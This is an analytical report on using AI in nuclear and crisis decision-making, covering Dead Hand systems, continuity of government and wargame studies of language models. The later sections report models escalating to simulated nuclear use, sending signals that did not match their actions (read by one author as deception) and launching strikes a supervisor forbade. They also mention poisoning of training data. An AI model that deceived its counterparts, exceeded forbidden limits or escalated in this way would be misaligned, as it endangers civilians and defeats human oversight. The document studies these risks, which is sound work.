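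Tests of this kind leave out rare events. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning system examines 10,000 harmless events a day and mistakes one in a million for an attack. That error rate would be excellent on almost any test, but it would produce a false alarm about every 100 days. Since nobody has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, every alarm so far would have been false. Training data is also scarce. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who opposed Mineiro in the debate, asked, "What is the training data set that we would use for nuclear war?" and answered, "Thankfully, we don't have one."

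Scharre also said that AI can't adapt to novel conditions. That was too sweeping even in January 2025, and newer models cope better with unfamiliar problems, but data from real wars is still scarce. He worried most that a system would perform well throughout peacetime, its users would stop checking it, and it would then fail in the first real crisis.

Most tests also lack a deceptive opponent. Predicting a river's level involves no deception, but a government planning an attack may hide its tanks under netting or stage an exercise to disguise its preparations. Hays adds that adversaries could poison an AI's training data or manipulate the data it receives during a crisis.

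Finally, a programming tool can run its code, see the error and try again, but a government can't go back and try something else after it has called up its reservists and watched the neighbour mobilize. A single forecast is also hard to judge. Researchers can grade a forecaster who gives 70 per cent to each of a hundred events by counting how many happen. A cabinet given a 70 per cent estimate about the cause of one blackout can't tell whether the estimate was good, even after it learns what the cause was.

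### Rivals who don't wait

A government might accept these doubts and still fear falling behind. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy treats adopting the technology as a race. If a rival's AI planner could jam satellites and move troops before the cabinet met, a country that relied on such meetings might lose before it could decide how to respond.

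Treaties would probably not remove this fear. Satellites can photograph missile silos and submarines under construction, but Lin points out that inspectors can't tell what a computer does without seeing the code that runs on it, and that a determined state could easily disguise the code. He concludes that limits on military AI would be fundamentally unverifiable. Automatic retaliation could also help a leader in bargaining by making a nuclear threat more believable, because the leader could no longer back down. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence website, sets out this argument and warns of the substantial risk that the machine would malfunction.

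Speed helps a state only if it has read the situation correctly. In a war scare, both governments may want to avoid a war, and the one that mobilizes first can bring on the war it feared. A panelist at the 2026 roundtable said that delay and human diplomacy can calm a nuclear crisis. A threatened state can also invest in forces and power grids that survive a first strike, so it doesn't need to move quickly. Fear of rivals is a good reason to do something, but it doesn't show that a state should hand crisis planning to an AI.

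This reply is weakest where it relies on submarines staying hidden. Lin warns that AI combined with better sensors might one day find them. A government that could no longer rely on its submarines would be under much more pressure to fire early, and the case for giving up launch on warning would be weaker. In 2019 Chambers and colleagues thought that Russia would need a dramatic improvement in tracking submarines to destroy most of the American nuclear force. If Russia made that improvement, the United States would need submarines that are harder to find, and a faster planner wouldn't help with that.

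### Lin's middle position

Lin's article, published in the *Texas National Security Review*, is the most careful attempt to weigh these costs and benefits for nuclear weapons. He is a Stanford researcher who trained as a physicist. He calls using AI for the launch decision absurd and its use to complete words in a routine report uncontroversial, and he is interested in everything between the two. He proposes five principles:

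1. Humans remain the most important element in nuclear command and control. Lin prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control" to a promise of a human in the loop, because a fully automated chain that ended in a confident recommendation to the president would technically keep that promise.
2. Governments should judge AI together with the rest of their nuclear posture. An error in warning software is less dangerous in a state that has no missiles it might need to launch quickly.
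3. States are very unlikely to reach acceptable agreements limiting AI in this field, because they couldn't verify them.
4. Each state can still reduce the risks from its own AI by choosing carefully where to use it.
5. AI can sometimes strengthen human control, for example by recognizing the walk of a person who tries to enter a weapons site, or by flagging worrying information about staff for a human to review.

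The fourth principle is the most practical because Lin gives six conditions that make a use of AI less risky. He wrote them for nuclear weapons, but they apply quite easily to two possible uses of AI in the blackout.

| Lin's condition | Predicting which generators will fail | Recommending whether to call up reservists |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes cost little | Usually | No |
| Companies pursue something similar | Yes | No |
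| People have time to review the output | Yes | An hour, perhaps |
| A clear truth exists to check it against | Yes, the generator fails or keeps running | No, the neighbour's intentions stay uncertain |
| The wider system works without the AI | Yes | Yes, if staff can still plan for themselves |
| Safeguards limit the worst failure | Yes, with spare generators | Hardly, once the neighbour has seen the troops |

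Lin says that a use makes more sense the more of these conditions it meets, but he declines to turn them into a score because they measure different things. This leaves the hardest cases unresolved, since a planner could meet four or five of the conditions and still be able to start a war. A cautious government would probably treat the last condition as compulsory whenever mistakes would be very harmful, which is stricter than anything Lin asks for.

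Even on his own terms, some uses suit an AI much better than others. Checking an evacuation plan in a quiet month meets most of the conditions, while advising a president during Blair's seven minutes fails at least four. In that case a mistake could kill millions, no company does anything comparable, nobody has time for a proper review, and a missile can't be recalled.

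## Could an AI take over if a country's leaders were dead or out of reach?

Governments have prepared for the loss of their leaders since early in the Cold War. Nearly all of their arrangements either find another person to decide or carry out a decision that a person made earlier. Handing power to a machine looks most tempting when a president is dead or out of reach, because advice is useless then and the alternative may be that nobody acts. But an AI planner would have to improve on the existing arrangements to be worth having.

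### How states fill the gap now

The usual methods of replacing lost leadership, succession and devolution to a distant site, both take time. Someone twelfth in line can't act until people have confirmed that the first eleven are dead or incapable, found her and accepted that she is in charge. After a nuclear strike on the capital, this could easily take longer than the next missile takes to arrive.

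Pre-delegation gives a subordinate authority in advance, for use under stated conditions, so no one has to find a leader first. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated authority to launch nuclear weapons in various circumstances. But more people can then start a nuclear war, including an officer who is mistaken or disobedient.

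Each British prime minister handwrites "letters of last resort" to the commanders of the country's four ballistic-missile submarines. A commander opens the letter only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the government. The contents are secret, but the options reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating, using the commander's own judgement and joining an ally's forces. A letter can be short because an experienced officer will read it and work out how it applies.

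The United States used to keep command missiles, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. If an attack had cut normal communications, one of these missiles could have broadcast launch orders to the surviving forces from high altitude, but a person with authority still had to give the order. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system combined command missiles with sensors and launch authority delegated in advance.

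### Perimeter, step by step

Perimeter, better known in the West as Dead Hand, entered service in 1985. Its purpose was to guarantee retaliation even if an American first strike killed the Soviet leadership. Valery Yarynich, who helped to develop it, gave the most detailed public account of how it worked:

1. A high official switches the system on during a crisis. Until then it is mostly dormant.
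2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.
3. If the sensors find such signs, the system checks whether it still has a link to the General Staff's war room. If it does, and there are no further signs of attack for some time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shuts down. Officials who could order a counterattack are presumably still alive.
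4. If the link is dead, authority to launch passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
5. The duty crew decides whether to fire the command missiles, which transmit launch orders to the remaining nuclear forces as they fly across the country.

On this account, the machine establishes that a nuclear weapon has exploded and that the General Staff is silent, and people then decide whether to retaliate. But they might not have much freedom to choose. David Hoffman, a historian of the system, describes three officers deep underground who would have little information beyond the system's findings and would know why their superiors had put them there.

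Yarynich thought Perimeter made a false alarm less dangerous. A leader who received a doubtful warning could switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died. This is an advantage over launch on warning, as long as the leader trusts the system enough to wait.

Former Soviet officials interviewed by an American defence contractor in the early 1990s disagreed about how automatic Perimeter was. Varfolomey Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, said the sensors could trigger a launch of all missiles automatically, even with every commander dead. Andrian Danilevich of the General Staff said the Soviets had considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous. Viktor Surikov, from a missile research institute, also said the Soviets had rejected it, on Korobushin's advice. Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party arms adviser, said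 the system was working by the early 1980s but someone had to activate it by hand.

A likely explanation is that engineers designed a fully automatic version and the military deployed one that kept a duty crew. Hoffman says the Soviets looked at the automatic design and found it crazy. More recent accounts, including Schwartz and Horowitz and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019), mostly support the semi-automatic version. Without Soviet documents, nobody outside Russia can be certain.

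Perimeter's present condition is even less clear. According to War on the Rocks, a former commander of Russia's missile forces has described it as improved and functioning, and some media reports claim that it now uses AI. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) points out that the original system was hard-coded to follow fixed rules. It shows that a state was willing to automate part of a nuclear decision, but its engineers could read every rule, which nobody can do with a large language model.

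### An American Dead Hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), two American deterrence specialists, proposed a system in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that would automate more than Perimeter did. They argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons were leaving presidents too little time to respond. A hypersonic cruise missile might hit its target six minutes after launch, and a stealthy cruise missile might arrive with hardly any warning.

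Lowther and McGiffin discussed four remedies. The United States could build forces able to absorb a first strike and then retaliate, adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed an attack coming, or station missiles close to its adversaries so that they would face the same danger and agree to negotiate. The fourth option was a command system based on AI. The president would approve responses in advance, and software would detect an attack, choose one of the approved responses and direct the forces to carry it out. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledged that this went further than Perimeter, because the system would determine the response from its own assessment of the attack.

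They were less committed to the idea than their title suggests. They admitted that AI was "no panacea" and that software can't learn nuclear war by playing it repeatedly, as it can with a board game. They wrote that their main concern was the shrinking time for decisions, whichever remedy the country chose.

In *Whither Skynet?*, a 2019 reply, O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, denied that leaders' time to respond to an attack was shrinking much. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary long-range missile but slower over a long route, so it gives leaders more warning. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo can threaten ports but can't reach a headquarters in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines could surprise Washington, but they could also do so during the Cold War.

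O'Brien also doubted that a computer could get an accurate picture of what was happening. Besides the risk of deception, sensors and communication links are very vulnerable once fighting starts. A program playing the board game Go has the position of every piece, but a command system after an attack might have no way to tell whether a silent radar had malfunctioned or been bombed. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* adds that developers have found it very hard to make AI resistant to manipulated inputs. AI models handle ambiguous information much better now than they did in 2019, but they still can't recover readings from a destroyed sensor.

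O'Brien suggested alternatives that would keep a human decision-maker alive or let the country go longer without one. They include mobile command posts, backup communications, letters of last resort for American submarines, and mid-air refuelling for the president's aircraft. All use technology the military already understands.

Chris McGuire, a former State Department expert on nuclear arms control, told ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that automation would add substantial risk for little benefit, because the United States has planned extensively for the loss of its leaders and trusts its forces to obey a launch order. He thinks Russia automated because it lacked that trust. McGuire is an American interpreting Russian motives, but if he is right, a government might want a Dead Hand in order to keep the decision away from officers like Petrov, who doubted the false alarm of 1983.

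McGuire insists that a human must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons, but he expects people to delegate many later decisions, perhaps some of them to AI. If a nuclear strike had already killed the leadership, his rule about the first decision might not settle who could order the response, or whether an AI could.

Lowther and McGiffin answered their critics five years later in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. They ruled out a general AI and described a more limited system with two modes. A newly elected president would go through a wide range of attack scenarios with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the software would process warnings faster and show the president which of those responses best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to the closest scenario and authorize the chosen response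 on its own. A president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the adversary that it was on.

To prevent errors, several algorithms of different designs would have to agree at each step that used AI, and a human would step in if they disagreed. This is a sensible precaution in peacetime, but it is weakest when the leaders are gone, because there may be no one with the authority to step in. The algorithms could also all accept the same false data, such as the training tape that caused a false warning of a Soviet missile attack in 1979.

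The peacetime conference is the best part of the plan. According to War on the Rocks, presidents don't take part in the regular nuclear exercises, so they would go through the process for the first time during a real attack. But a president could hold such a conference without buying any AI.

The authors say their system gives AI no authority to make decisions, because the president has already chosen every response. But the software would still decide whether an attack was real and which scenario it resembled. Suppose a president has chosen one response to a Russian attack on missile silos and another to a Chinese attack on Pacific bases. If a single warhead from an unidentified submarine then destroyed an American port, the response chosen for the closest scenario could be to fire at the wrong country. Automatic mode would also conflict with the stated American policy of keeping a human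 in the loop for the use of nuclear weapons.

### Would an automated threat be more believable?

A Dead Hand is supposed to prevent an attack by convincing the enemy that retaliation is certain. Thomas Schelling, a theorist of nuclear strategy, compared nuclear standoffs to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. An automatic launch system is meant to work the same way, by removing the option not to retaliate.

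Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in the United Kingdom. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. They then read that he had explicitly threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In some versions Putin kept control of the launch, and in others an AI system would launch automatically. The table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat under human control.

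| Respondents | Belief that Russia would fire if NATO crossed the line | Support for crossing it | Fear of a mistaken launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher | Lower: 20% strongly opposed, against 10.9% | Over 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No clear difference | Higher |
| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | No clear difference: 39.1%, against 38.5% | About 9 points lower | No clear difference |

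The first survey stated that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. The researchers removed this sentence from the two later surveys to make the test harder. That may be why the effect on the public's willingness to resist became unclear.

Oddly, automation made members of Parliament more willing to back down, but it did not make them think a launch was more likely. The researchers suggest that the members may have felt less sure of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer, or that they may have thought an unprecedented threat would give them an easier excuse to offer voters for backing down. The effect of automation was small. On a seven-point scale, making the threat explicit moved their support by 0.39 points, and automating it added another 0.18.

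Respondents also learned from the survey that British and American intelligence had confirmed the automated system was switched on. A real government would probably lack that information. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge in their 2026 article that outsiders would find it extremely hard to verify such a system and that states would be tempted to bluff.

These experiments are about a living leader using automation to get away with an invasion, so they provide only indirect evidence about retaliation after a leader's death. In that case, an attacker may mainly doubt whether anyone is left who can respond, and submarines and surviving commanders address that doubt without automation. Schwartz and Horowitz advise NATO countries never to automate nuclear launch. They recommend stronger retaliatory forces instead, partly because a state that feels secure has less reason to build a Dead Hand.

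### Keeping the rest of the state going

A country that has lost its leaders also needs someone to restore power, pay salaries and appoint new officials. American state constitutions contain some of the most explicit law on this. In 1957 the federal government proposed a model clause on continuity of government, and 35 states adopted versions of it between 1959 and 1966 (Daleo, 2009, *State Constitutions and Legislative Continuity in a 9/11 World*). Fourteen did so on a single day in November 1960.

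Wisconsin's version, reproduced in 50 Constitutions' *Section 34. Continuity of Government*, requires the legislature to provide for "prompt and temporary succession to the powers and duties of public offices" if an enemy attack makes the holders unavailable. The clauses have little effect by themselves, so legislatures have to pass laws under them. Daleo found that eleven states had created what he calls shadow legislatures, in which unelected members of the public would replace missing legislators with full voting powers. Eleven states had also arranged to suspend quorum requirements after an attack. Such plans are still being proposed. Vote Finchem's *Finchem introduces Designated Survivor bill for state continuity amid rising threats*, a page on an Arizona senator's own website, promotes a bill to designate a survivor for that state's government.

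Nobody knows exactly what the constitutional clauses permit. Frazier (2024), in *In Event of an (AI) Emergency*, notes that legislatures have rarely invoked them, so judges haven't examined which events trigger them or what powers they confer. He writes about emergencies that AI causes, such as attacks on infrastructure or interference in elections, and doesn't propose AI as a substitute for officials. He wants scholars to interpret the clauses before an emergency. He also notes that during the COVID-19 pandemic, governors in many states lost legal and public support for sweeping emergency action, while many legislatures gained authority.

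In the three-day blackout, the invented cabinet doesn't know whether an enemy or a bad software update is responsible. Under a clause like Wisconsin's, emergency succession might be lawful if an enemy caused the blackout but not if an update did. An AI planner that activated the clause would be making a legal judgement about who should govern, on evidence that ministers found inconclusive.

The clauses also transfer powers between people who hold public offices, and the general limits on delegating public power would still apply. Software could keep doing work that officials had already authorized, which is a reasonable inference but not settled law. It could preserve land registers and court records, run water pumps and power stations, pay salaries from money the legislature had already approved, and carry out an evacuation plan whose conditions had been met.

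A person with authority would have to approve new spending, suspend a law, fill a vacant office or impose a curfew that no existing order covered. Even a surviving governor may lack some of these powers. Daleo notes that Alabama's governor can't appropriate money in an emergency, and that Tennessee's constitution requires the legislature to declare a need before the governor calls out the militia. An AI planner could draft the necessary documents, but they would have no legal force until the right person signed them.

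Software could probably help most by finding the successor. It could keep an up-to-date list of successors, try to reach each one by phone, radio and satellite, check their identities and have a briefing ready. This would shorten the dangerous period without a leader, without giving the software any power to govern. People would still have to confirm each death or absence, because a fault or an intruder could otherwise mark a living president as unreachable and so remove her from office.

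### Approved plans and new plans

Supporters of automation may argue, with some truth, that software carrying out a pre-approved plan is only obeying the people who approved it. FEMA's passive triggers rest on the same idea. But a plan always leaves something to decide later, and existing and proposed systems differ in how much they leave open and who decides it.

| Arrangement | What leaders settle beforehand | Who or what decides the rest |
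|---|---|---|
| Letter of last resort | What the prime minister wants done | The submarine's commander judges whether the government is gone |
| Perimeter, on the semi-automatic account | The rules and the decision to switch it on | Sensors detect an attack and the duty crew decides whether to launch |
| Automatic mode in the American proposal | A response for each scenario | Software judges whether an attack is real and which scenario fits |
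| An AI planner that makes new plans | A general goal, such as restoring order | Software chooses the actions as well |

The third arrangement is closer to the fourth than its supporters admit. The software can't invent a new response, which is an important limit, but matching an unexpected attack to a list of expected ones still requires judgement. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, raised a related problem on ChinaTalk. A president might approve "option 1A", after which autonomous weapons would find and strike targets without further approval. He was speculating about a time decades away, but approval of a broad enough plan could authorise almost any action.

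Civil plans have the same weakness. Suppose ministers have approved a rule that hospitals get diesel first when the grid fails. Software that reroutes a lorry around a closed bridge is still carrying out the plan. But if there is only enough diesel for half of the hospitals and the rule doesn't rank them, any choice the software makes is a new plan. A practical test is whether the officials who approved the plan would recognize the result as something they had agreed to. Engineers can often list the possible results of a fixed set of rules and ask those officials about them, but they can't do this for an AI planner that writes its own instructions.

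A government could tell the software to stop whenever no approved plan fits, and to give up its temporary powers as soon as a lawful successor appears. For nuclear weapons, stopping is usually tolerable, because submarines can stay hidden at sea while the country finds someone with authority. But hospital generators may have only a few hours of fuel left. If no official can be found in that time, letting software divide the remaining diesel would be much easier to defend than letting it choose a nuclear target.

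## How do AI models behave in simulated crises?

Language models that play national leaders in simulated crises tend to escalate, and some use nuclear weapons readily. How readily they do so depends on the model, the rules of the game and even the language the model reasons in. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of nuclear use in all eight games with a deadline, but in only one of six without one. Such tests are the most direct evidence of what an AI planner might recommend in a war scare, but it is much less certain that they predict how it would behave in a real one.

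### The first wargames

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Schneider and colleagues (2024) tested five language models. In each simulation, copies of one model ran eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day they chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from peace negotiations to a nuclear strike, and a language model then described the consequences. All five models escalated to some degree and tended to start arms races. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but a few runs ended in nuclear attacks, and the researchers found it hard to predict when a model would escalate.

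GPT-4-Base was the most warlike model. It was also the only one without reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as Elbaum and Panter (2025) point out in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. In this stage of training, people rate a model's answers, and the training rewards the kind they prefer. RLHF may therefore make models more restrained, but one model without it is weak evidence for that.

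Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had language models and national-security experts play the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, writes of this study that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, write only that they can be. The game had no nuclear options, so it doesn't show whether people would have held back from nuclear weapons where models did not.

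In 2025, Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models and got results similar to Rivera's, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). Better reasoning didn't remove the danger, and some models launched simulated nuclear strikes that a supervisor had forbidden.

### Payne's tournament

Payne, a professor of defence studies at King's College London, ran the best-known experiment. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One country had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

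On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, publicly signaled what it intended to do and privately chose what it would actually do. The signal didn't have to match the action. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne's software gave each action a number for scoring, but the models saw only descriptions in words.

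The software also caused random accidents. When a model chose any nuclear action, even announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, the software had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing that choice with one up to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of games.

The table gives the share of each model's 14 games in which it reached a given level. Tactical strikes hit military targets, while strategic ones destroy cities.

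| Level reached, or a higher one | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as alerts | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Payne reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games. King's College London, announcing the results, instead said that the models had threatened nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of scenarios. Payne's figure may slightly overstate use, because he counts every action from the first tactical strike upwards. Two of the higher actions are threats to destroy cities, which are far from restrained but which a model could make without having fired anything.

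All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which it had been told that the enemy was about to strike first. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice through accidents, after choosing a series of tactical strikes in one game and a final nuclear warning in the other. Payne notes that it described the tactical strikes as limited to military targets. An accident then turned them into an attack on cities, which is a good reason to worry about any plan that relies on stopping one step short of catastrophe.

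Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one, though models that were losing sometimes reduced the violence. The mildest action any model chose was returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times, or in about 7 per cent of choices.

Nuclear attacks rarely made the other side back down. Payne reports in his main text that opponents de-escalated after 18 per cent of actions at or above the tactical threshold, while his appendix gives four cases out of 28, or 14 per cent. On either figure, a plan to end the crisis with a small nuclear strike would usually have failed.

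### Signals and deadlines

Payne recorded signals separately from actions, which made it possible to measure how often each model did what it had announced. GPT-5.2 and Claude matched their signals about three-quarters of the time and Gemini half the time. Claude matched 84 per cent of its signals at low levels of conflict, but at higher levels it usually did something more aggressive than it had announced. This would matter to a government even if a planner only drafted documents. During the invented three-day blackout, the same system might write both a calming message to the neighbouring country and the orders to move troops.

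Payne interprets many of these mismatches as deliberate deception, which is hard to establish from the numbers. In one of his main examples, GPT-5.2 acts with restraint for 18 turns and then surprises its opponent with all-out nuclear war. On that final turn, GPT-5.2 announced a campaign of tactical strikes and chose exactly that, but the accident escalated it to all-out war.

Deadlines reversed the ranking of the models. Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, when the side holding more territory would win. In eleven of those twelve, one side won outright by gaining a decisive lead, and six ended more than two turns before the deadline.

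| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% (6 of 6) | 33% (2 of 6) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% (0 of 4) | 75% (6 of 8) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25% (1 of 4) | 38% (3 of 8) |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually said it would show restraint and then did, and its opponents learned that they could safely push further. With a deadline, it escalated sharply when it was about to lose. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it called nuclear use extremely dangerous but wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then launched a tactical nuclear strike and won the contest.

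Both groups contain very few games, and some of the scenarios with deadlines also had much more alarming instructions. One stated that survival required "decisive nuclear action", and another that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario. The mineral contest is probably his best evidence for the deadline, because GPT-5.2 still used nuclear weapons even though the scenario threatened economic decline rather than destruction.

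If the deadline effect is real, a planner that seems cautious in a ministry's exercises without time pressure might act less cautiously when the border could be lost by morning. Payne recommends testing models under different time limits as well as in different scenarios.

### A game that rewarded escalation

Under Payne's rules, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points ended the game. A model that made a concession would therefore lose territory unless its opponent conceded even more. Threats to destroy cities also counted for much less until one side had used nuclear weapons. The score included territory and military losses, but not civilian deaths.

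The instructions also discouraged concessions. In several scenarios, they warned that backing down would cause allies to defect or invite challenges around the world. There was no reward for a compromise that left both countries intact. It is therefore less surprising that the models made no concessions, and a human player trying to win might have made none either.

The rules can't fully explain the escalation, though. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a scenario about a threatened alliance, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. When Claude played itself, the game reached nuclear use on turn four and ended on turn seven, although the scenario was different. Models also escalated in Rivera's earlier game, which had no scoring for victory. A reasonable guess is that models already have some tendency to escalate and that Payne's scoring made them escalate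 much further.

Press coverage made the results look clearer than they were. Payne's tournament had no human players, but Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reported that the models had used nuclear weapons more often and earlier than humans in the same scenarios. The software inserted accidental escalations at random, and these occurred in 86 per cent of games, but Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, took those games as cases where models had escalated beyond their own reasoning.

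### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen and colleagues tested more models on more questions and found much less nuclear use. Their benchmark comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, the company that leads the Thunderforge planning project. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (3 December 2026) opposes letting AI make nuclear decisions. The company has a commercial interest in governments using AI for planning, but the researchers have published their scenarios and the models' answers, so others can check the work.

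International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios. Of these, 76 were about escalation in a crisis, and 25 each were about arms control, stopping another country's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons. The researchers expanded the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by varying the countries and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

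In the escalation scenarios, a model advised a nuclear-armed country and chose one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. ERNIE chose a nuclear option least often, in 8 per cent of its answers, and GLM most often, in 23 per cent. Both are Chinese models. Nearly all of the nuclear choices were threats. Nuclear use made up less than 2 per cent of each model's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it.

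These figures aren't directly comparable with Payne's. He recorded whether a model crossed a threshold at any point in a game that could last 40 turns, while Jensen and colleagues counted individual answers. A model with a small chance of escalating on each turn could easily escalate at least once in a long game. The benchmark also had no opponent that could provoke the model and no territory to win.

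A model's behaviour in a crisis was a poor predictor of its behaviour in other areas of nuclear policy. Claude was among the models that escalated least forcefully, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. Gemini refused in 69 per cent of its arms control answers, although it was the model that most often chose not to escalate in a crisis. When asked whether a country should build nuclear weapons, every model advised against it at least 99 per cent of the time. A government that tested a planner only in simulated crises would therefore learn little about how it might draft a treaty position.

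The models' answers also varied widely by country. Averaged across the models, nuclear options made up about 31 per cent of answers when the models advised North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because real countries have different nuclear doctrines. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In an earlier benchmark that Elbaum and Panter describe, models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. That test covered escalation in general and used older models, but the reversal is a reason not to assume that a model has one fixed view of each country.

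Making the wording more urgent had a smaller effect. The researchers added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The share of nuclear answers rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, and did not change significantly for the other five models. When the sentences mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's share changed significantly.

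Multiple-choice questions leave out much of what a real adviser would suggest, such as consulting an ally, sending a private message or asking for more information. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 19 per cent of escalation answers and 14 of 24 arms control answers. Most of the alternatives the models wrote were close to one of the listed options with conditions attached. All 14 arms control alternatives proposed conditional cooperation, so the high refusal rates in arms control may partly reflect questions that allowed only yes or no.

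### The same question, a different answer

The researchers ran each escalation prompt five times, changing only the order of the options, which they shuffled each time. All five runs gave the same answer on just 43 per cent of the prompts.

| Model | All five answers the same | Both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
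| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

Some of this disagreement is mild, such as the difference between threatening conventional force and using it. But in 24 per cent of cases, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. In 11 per cent, its answers included both a nuclear option and no escalation at all.

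If a planner recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, a minister who asks it once has a 20 per cent chance of getting that advice, and no way to know that another run would probably have produced something milder. If she asks three times, she has a roughly even chance of seeing the threat at least once. A safety test with only one run would miss it four times out of five.

The problem grows with the number of choices in a plan. If a planner would repeat each of ten independent choices 90 per cent of the time, it would produce the same ten-step plan only about 35 per cent of the time. Officials who rehearsed one plan on Monday might receive a different one on Tuesday from the same facts. Some variation is useful while people are looking for ideas, but it is dangerous once hospitals, power companies and army units have started preparing for a particular plan.

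Staff could reduce the risk by running the planner many times and showing ministers the full range of answers. If the answers varied widely, ministers would at least know that the recommendation was fragile. But consistent answers could still be wrong. Gemini, the most consistent model on escalation, also chose nuclear use most often.

Human advisers disagree too, and Jensen and colleagues didn't ask any experts the same questions, so it is unknown whether 43 per cent is worse than the result a group of generals would get. But a general who changed his advice within five minutes would normally have to explain why, whereas the model gives each answer without access to the previous one.

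### How much can instructions reduce escalation?

Elbaum and Panter think the alarm about AI escalation is exaggerated, because users can reduce escalation without technical skill. They repeated Rivera's 14-day game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They changed the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and added short instructions. They ran each version ten times. Peaceful actions scored as low as −2, and nuclear escalation scored 60.

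| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None, with temperature at 1.0 | 6.37 | |
| Add 50 words of research findings on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Ask the model to weigh its goals against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 | 28% |
| Lower the temperature to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Lower the temperature almost to zero | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask the model to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

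Asking the model to think about de-escalation also eliminated nuclear actions, which were already rare. Giving the model background knowledge helped much less than instructing it to apply that knowledge. Anyone setting up a planner can add such an instruction with almost no effort.

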